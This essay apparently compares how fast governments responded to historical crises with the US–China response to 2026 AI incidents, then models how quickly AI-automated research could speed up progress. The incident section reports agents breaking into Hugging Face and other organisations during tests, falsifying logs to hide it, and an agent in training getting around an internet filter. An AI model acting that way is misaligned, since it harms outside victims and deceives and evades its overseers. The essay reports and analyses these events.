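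But the treaty came quickly partly because the negotiators left out the hardest question, which was how to ban underground tests. Such a ban would have required inspections, since seismometers could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Atmospheric tests were much easier to detect from outside the country, so banning them required no inspectors. Both countries had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and they kept testing underground for almost three more decades. States did not adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty and went on to test in the atmosphere.

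The exchange that ended the missile crisis was faster still, and it may be the best evidence that great powers can make real concessions in days. The Soviet Union gave up a major military advantage, and the United States gave up missiles it had promised to an ally. Only two leaders had to agree, and both feared a nuclear war within days. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving on the decks of Soviet ships, so the deal survived Fidel Castro's refusal to let inspectors into Cuba. Kennedy could also keep the American concession secret, which made the deal easier to defend at home. These conditions were unusual. The missiles had been in Cuba for only weeks, so removing them restored the earlier situation, and the leaders did not have to write rules for future weapons.

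Syria gave up more than either superpower did in 1963, and did so faster, but it was under pressure that nobody could apply to the United States or the Soviet Union. The case suggests that strong states can quickly impose a deep agreement on a weak one, though the weak state may not fully honour it.

States can also reach a deep agreement more slowly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. It began with a partial cut in CFCs, and in 1990 states agreed to phase them out completely and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Countries have since eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. They did this by strengthening an existing agreement over several years, and a faster-moving danger might not allow that much time.

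### How long do agreements usually take?

Data on ordinary negotiations give some idea of what makes them slow. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli recorded how long 170 multilateral negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) analysed 168 agreements and found that the length of the talks depended on whether a non-state actor made the first proposal.

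The hotline, the test ban and the American–Russian deal on Syria were each negotiated by only two or three governments. This fits what Moser and Rose found in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, a study of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. The Chernobyl conventions, which dozens of states negotiated, are an exception, but their prepared texts may have made up for the size of the group.

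There is also some evidence that depth slows negotiations. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that deeper trade agreements take longer to negotiate and ratify. One reason it gives is that reducing non-tariff barriers often interferes with national policies, which governments are more sensitive about. A shallow deal can be quick even without a crisis. India and Sri Lanka, for example, concluded a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days.

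Governments can also save time by making an agreement temporary. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those with no fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as temporary ones. A likely reason is that governments fight harder over terms they may have to live with indefinitely. Resolution 1373 is an exception, since it has no end date but was the fastest measure in the table.

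Other studies measure delays after negotiations end. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examines how long 61 environmental treaties involving European countries took to get from adoption to entry into force. Korula notes that such treaties often require large economic sacrifices, which can discourage states from ratifying them. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines ratification delays for disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020.

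These studies measure different stages, so they cannot provide an average response time to compare with the table. Counting from the first negotiating session would leave out the long wait before WHO's members agreed to start talks, and counting from adoption would leave out all the bargaining as well. The trade and duration studies are still useful because their samples do not consist of famous responses to disasters. They support, independently of the cases here, the view that small groups and limited commitments save time.

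### The crises nobody studies

The table has 15 rows but only 11 shocks, and agreements that followed the same shock are not independent. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so most combinations have no case. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to decide that the incentives must have been aligned in 1986 and not in 2020.

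The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Chernobyl and the Montreal Protocol partly because they led to treaties. The newsletter deliberately included cases with different results, but it looked for events that writers on AI governance often mention. A fairer sample would start with a list of serious crises, chosen without regard to what governments did next.

Such a list would include many crises that led to slow agreement or none, so fast agreement would look considerably rarer than it does in the table. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed infected meat until 1992, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on preventing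 major industrial accidents until 1993.

The starting dates are debatable too. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole but 13 years from the first warning about CFCs. Regulators were already revising bank rules when credit markets began to freeze in 2007, a year before Lehman failed. Counting from the most dramatic day credits the crisis with work that experts and officials had been doing for years.

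This resembles an old complaint about international law. In *International Law*, an article first published in 2002, Charlesworth (2025) wrote, "International lawyers revel in a good crisis." Her example was NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict. She argued that lawyers had picked a few contested facts and treated them as settled. They debated whether the bombing was legal but paid little attention to the earlier peace settlement that had left Kosovo out, or to conditions there afterwards. Each new crisis then restarted the same debate, with little reference to previous ones.

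Michael Reisman, whose work Charlesworth criticises, defended the study of international incidents because they show what powerful governments expect of one another, which legal texts may not. This is a reasonable defence of studying crises, and nobody can measure a response time without choosing a shock, but it does not answer her point about what such a study leaves out. *From crisis to epoch*, a lecture given 22 years after her article, agrees that the focus on crises has narrowed the field and takes up her call to look more widely.

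Her criticism applies particularly well to the Chernobyl case. A history that begins on 26 April 1986 leaves out the guidelines that experts had already written when no crisis required them. States have also made some agreements without a disaster. They adopted the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before anyone had fought over either place.

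## What did governments do after the AI shocks of 2026?

Governments faced no comparable AI crisis until 2026. That spring a new AI model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In July a swarm of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into an outside company's systems during a test. The United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents 71 days after the breach became public, but did not agree on any limit to AI development.

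| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from public release |
| May | – | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI |
| 11–13 July | – | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | 4 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | 14 | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
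| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | 46 | Anthropic announces pauses of its own |
| 23 September | 69 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the UN Security Council |
| 25 September | 71 | The White House announces the US–China dialogue and incident channel |
| 16 November | 123 | The United States tightens its restrictions on AI chips |
| 19 November | 126 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

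### Mythos and the Beijing meeting

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before. Xi met American leaders near San Francisco in 2023, and officials held talks in Switzerland the next year. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon moved the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally suspects a trap when Washington proposes limits on a technology. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

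According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company did not release it to the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing in May. One senior official said it was still undecided what form the channel would take and how formal it would be.

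Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, China's foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" meant mainly to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

Trump and Xi took only weeks to decide to talk, whereas WHO's members took 671 days to decide to negotiate a pandemic treaty. But the two leaders had already planned to meet, needed nobody else's consent, and could revive an idea their governments had discussed in 2023.

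### The breaches

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to the American broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The first public report came from the victim, Hugging Face, as it did in 1986 when Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl. OpenAI took four more days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The research organisation METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, day 41.

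Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered this incident, because it involved an American company and an Australian victim. States had no general treaty on AI incidents, like the 1986 notification convention for nuclear accidents, that would have required the United States to warn Australia.

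### What the two governments announced in September

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The briefing placed no obligations on anyone. The United States and China could each veto a Council order, and their officials were already negotiating separately.

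The weekend before, Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. They discussed uncontrolled AI agents and the danger that non-state actors would use AI for cyber or biological attacks. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

The White House published the results late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit. China's list, which appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments on AI:

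- a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November
- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though it does not link this to AI.

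Neither list contains a limit on training, a safety standard, an inspection or a penalty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, ruled out some of these in advance, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said that the United States would not put the brakes on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

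Both governments had agreed to establish the channel, but a week later Bessent still had to work out how it would operate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that Bessent planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Day 71 is therefore only the date of an announcement, and the response was still incomplete in late November.

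### What would count as an incident?

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The 1986 notification convention specifies both for nuclear accidents.

| Question | US–China channel, late November 2026 | Notification convention of 1986 |
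|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | No public definition | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety |
| Is notice compulsory? | No public commitment | Yes, "forthwith" |
| What must a government report? | No public list | The time, place and nature of the accident, the release, and protective measures |
| Who runs the line? | No public decision | Contact points that are continuously available |
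| Who else receives the warning? | Nobody, as far as is known | The IAEA and any state that may be affected |

Specialists who spoke to VOA in the autumn suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought governments might report an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

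The Hugging Face breach would clearly meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The American proposal required a threat to national security, and it is hard to say whether the breach was one. So even if the two governments had had a working channel in July, they could have disagreed about whether to use it.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can admit an accident without accusing anyone, but it would probably report an attack as a complaint against the other side. In the first hours it may not know which has happened, just as Hugging Face had to report a breach before OpenAI had identified its origin. Sisson also says that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

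Governments also cannot tell each other about incidents that companies have not reported to them. Triolo expects each country to need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Technical staff would have to run the channel between them, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes. In October, Bessent described American reviews of new models as voluntary but said the administration could intervene if a laboratory ignored safety concerns.

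Secrecy is also a problem, because a useful warning about an escaped agent would describe what it can do and which weaknesses it exploited, and a rival could use that information. Triolo said the channel could be useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

None of this would have to take years. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed a hotline agreement that specified the telegraph and radio routes, and the line opened 71 days later. But they only had to connect two capitals, without defining an accident or requiring private companies to report one.

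### Chips, then Shenzhen

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the direct alert channel and warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

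Exchanging test methods would do more than a hotline, because it could help either country prevent an incident. It would also give both sides some common terms for working out what caused an incident. But Bessent was describing an exchange he expected to happen, and sharing a method does not oblige anyone to use it.

Six days later, and three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They followed a scandal over an alleged relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Beijing denied the allegation. The restrictions served the American aim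 of staying ahead, whatever prompted their timing.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer regional coordination on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed care.

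The two presidents then talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said both leaders wanted people to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and did not want it to be "autonomous for major military actions".

This agreement could be much wider than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions.

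Bessent's wording leaves the rule's scope unclear. A requirement that humans take part in "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, but one limited to "major" actions might cover little more than the launch of a campaign. A human could also be "involved" just by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

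The United States is meanwhile building up its autonomous forces. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). People could still be in charge of such a command, so it doesn't necessarily contradict what Bessent described, but it shows why a definition would matter.

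Trump sounded more open to rules after the meeting than before it. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks can be reconciled with his speech, because his administration objects to worldwide rules and institutions, and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, but will discuss limited measures directly with Beijing. For now, the bilateral talks are therefore almost the only route to an agreement that includes both leading AI powers.

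It is unclear whether the channel works yet. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that it was open or named an office to run it. It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange separately or whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as that exchange.

### The companies moved first

OpenAI moved to contain its agents on 20 July, the day it linked them to the attack. On 7 August it paused internal work on its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, where the work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, day 33, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite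 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents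 had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies could act in days or weeks because each was stopping its own work and did not need a rival's consent. For the same reason, they could start again whenever they chose. OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest training run 28 days before the two governments announced the channel, and began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September.

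The August pauses gave negotiators little extra time because nobody had tied the pauses to the diplomatic talks. They covered only some activities at two companies and ended before the governments had announced anything. A longer pause would have raised the question of what competitors were doing meanwhile.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found no clear answer. She argues that in practice the answer seems to be that a larger lead is always better. If she is right, the United States could keep widening its lead without ever feeling safe enough to slow down, and export controls would not make a joint pause any more likely.

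### Was the breach the cause?

It is doubtful that the Hugging Face breach led to the September announcement, which came 71 days after the breach was disclosed. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue when they met in May, and officials had been discussing an emergency channel before that meeting. On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, Reuters reported that officials from both countries planned to hold AI talks in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi's state visit also gave both sides a deadline unrelated to the breach.

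If Mythos counts as the shock, the two governments took five to six months to announce a channel. States took about as long to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, which had full legal texts.

Chinese and American sources also gave other motives for the talks, but both accounts are self-serving because each presents the other side as the one with reason to worry. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. Bessent told Axios that Beijing had become more worried about its own freely available models, and mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

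The summer's breaches may still have influenced the talks. In May, Bessent stressed the danger of non-state actors obtaining powerful models. By autumn, he also listed uncontrolled agents among the subjects he had discussed with He. A breach by hundreds of agents would explain the addition, but American officials had already raised runaway AI in 2024.

### A first step, or a substitute for one?

The optimistic reading is that two rivals agreed on a first measure ten weeks after a serious incident, as states have after other crises. After Chernobyl, states first accepted duties to warn and assist each other, and after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union first set up a hotline. The AI channel has several features of fast agreements: only two governments had to consent, they had already discussed the idea, and neither had to give up anything important. Chris McGuire,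 a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also thought dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considered a simple conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal.

It is also unfair to expect governments to respond as they did to Chernobyl after an incident that did far less harm. Governments sometimes take no international action after a near miss, as happened after Three Mile Island. A channel that officials have practised using could save days in a worse crisis, even if it looks unimpressive now.

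The less hopeful reading is that the shocks barely affected the competition. After the September summit the United States tightened its chip controls, and after Shenzhen Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that America had to stay ahead and that its laboratories' progress was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. When Axios asked him in October about executives who feared losing control of their systems, he left the decision to the companies, though he wanted them to stay in the lead: "Well, then they should slow down."

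The evidence up to late November fits the less hopeful reading better. In 1986 states began with a text that set out a trigger, a duty and a contact point, and it was in force by day 184. The 2026 announcement names a channel but no trigger, duty or contact point, and the governments have not publicly shown that they have added them since. The 2026 response would compare better with 1986 if they published an operating agreement in the next few months.

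Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. That is 151 to 152 days after the Hugging Face disclosure, almost exactly as long as the Chernobyl conventions took. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, but Trump has not said publicly who will lead the Chinese delegation, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. They may have little time for AI, because they must also settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

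## How fast could AI capabilities grow once AI does the research?

The faster AI improves, the more the slow progress on the US–China incident channel matters. In the extreme case, a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, even without more computer chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research. The paper's 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their calculation uses a short formula with very uncertain inputs. The few existing measurements suggest that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to start an intelligence explosion.

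### The feedback loop

AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. Some of this work leads to a better model, for example by improving the training data or by cutting the computation needed to run the model. The company then uses the new model for research. If the model needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. If it is more capable, each copy does more useful research. Either way, the company gets more research done without hiring anyone, and can find the next improvement sooner.

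AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models working on AI research problems for up to eight hours generated about 500,000 tokens per run. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

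Having many AI researchers may not be enough to make capabilities grow quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is equally doubtful that millions of mediocre AI researchers could replace a few excellent ones.

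AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips, and by earning more revenue as it improves, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. A company can start using an improved AI system almost at once, but manufacturers take years to build factories and produce new chips, so models of a takeoff lasting months usually treat the supply of chips as fixed.

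### The growth formula

Most estimates of how fast the software loop could run use a formula from economics, which Charles Jones developed in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

*g* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The symbols mean:

- *A*: the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work a model does per unit of computation (earlier, *A* stood for the date of an agreement)
- *g*: the growth rate of *A*, as a proportion per year
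- *L*: the size of the research workforce, human or AI
- λ (lambda): how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta): how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve.
- *k*: a constant that depends on the units.

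While humans do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *L*, and letting *k* absorb the constant of proportion, gives

*g* = *k* · *A*^(λ − β)

Researchers usually express the returns to research effort as the ratio *r* = λ/β. As the software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, fades if *r* is below 1, and continues at a steady percentage each year if *r* is exactly 1.

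The formula also gives the speed of the acceleration. Because *g* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), its own growth rate is (λ − β) times the growth rate of *A*, which is *g*. Since λ − β equals β(*r* − 1),

d*g*/d*t* = β(*r* − 1) · *g*²

Let *t* be the number of years since AI took over all the research, and *g*₀ the growth rate at that moment. Dividing by *g*² and integrating gives 1/*g* = 1/*g*₀ − β(*r* − 1)*t*, which for *r* above 1 is the same as

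*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − *ct*), where *c* = β(*r* − 1)*g*₀

Progress is twice as fast as at the start when *ct* reaches 0.5, and ten times as fast when it reaches 0.9.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. For the starting pace, Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

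With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The continuous formula gives a similar result. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *c* is about 0.63 a year, and *ct* reaches 0.9, which is a tenfold speed-up, after 17 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time at the start, before any acceleration, *c* is about 0.72 a year and the tenfold speed-up comes after 15 months. The table uses the lower value of *c*.

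| Months after full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 9.5 | 2 times |
| 15 | 5 times |
| 17 | 10 times |
| 18.8 | 100 times |
| 19 | Infinite |

For most of the first year, progress would be less than twice as fast as now. Over the next few months, it would speed up more than it had in all the months before.

The result is sensitive to *r*. With the same β and first doubling, a tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months if *r* is 1.2 and about nine months if *r* is 1.9. The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way, and Tadepalli does the same. Keeping *r* at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

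The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and nobody knows when that will be. AI would probably have sped up progress considerably before then, making the starting pace faster than today's.

### What could slow the loop down

Research has had diminishing returns in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The value of *r* shows whether a growing AI workforce could overcome diminishing returns in AI research. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with those of Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

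| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |

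Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The historical data may also exaggerate *r*, because companies were rapidly adding chips at the time. Some ideas work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so part of the apparent improvement in software may come from more hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

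Tasks that AI cannot do could limit how much it speeds up research. If humans still have to choose which experiments to run, for example, faster coding helps only until they can't choose experiments fast enough to keep up. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Tadepalli's model allows for such bottlenecks. It separates AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation). Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur. If only capability improves, the company just spreads the same chips over more tasks.

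He estimates capability growth from the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only humans could do before, which is comfortably fast enough. Efficiency growth is much closer to the minimum needed. The computation that AI needs for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency is improving only slightly faster than the effort going into it, which gives the *r* of 1.07 in the table.

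When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. Among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, 85 per cent produced an explosion, compared with none among the slowest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a temporary "growth spurt" if it helps with some parts of research more than others. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that step free would only double training's efficiency. AI is likely to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, which are expensive to test properly.

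**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Millions of AI systems doing research might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) found that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause one. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs in the same proportion, so a company still has to choose between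 them. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller tests, and AI might get better at this.

**Data.** Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly made up for this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research, where a program can often measure whether a change helped, but it suits biology much less because checking a result may require a slow laboratory test.

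Automating AI research could lead to very rapid improvement in only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at the wider range of tasks that matter to the economy. Such an AI could still be dangerous, particularly if it were good at breaking into computer systems.

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a larger workforce cannot finish them overnight. But developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods let them reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can reduce the delay.

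### Why growth cannot become infinite

With *c* at 0.63, the formula gives infinite growth after 19 months, which is impossible. Nobody in this debate seems to believe that would happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that researchers treat the formula as a useful description of part of the process, and that it stops applying before growth becomes infinite.

He argues that it must stop because each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. Researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, even a day, only a limited number of trips fit into a year. Each trip adds a limited amount, so the total stays finite. The formula leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous.

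Ord considers it plausible that progress would start at the steady pace human researchers can manage, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, progress would become steady again, but much faster than before. It would finally level off as AI approaches some limit, which could be the best that current chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, or something well short of either.

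Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He asks how much further improvement each small gain causes in the next development cycle, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects. If each gain causes one twice as large in the next cycle, and a cycle takes three months, the gains can at most double every three months, however much research the company does in between. As ideas get harder to find, this multiplier can fall below one and end the explosion.

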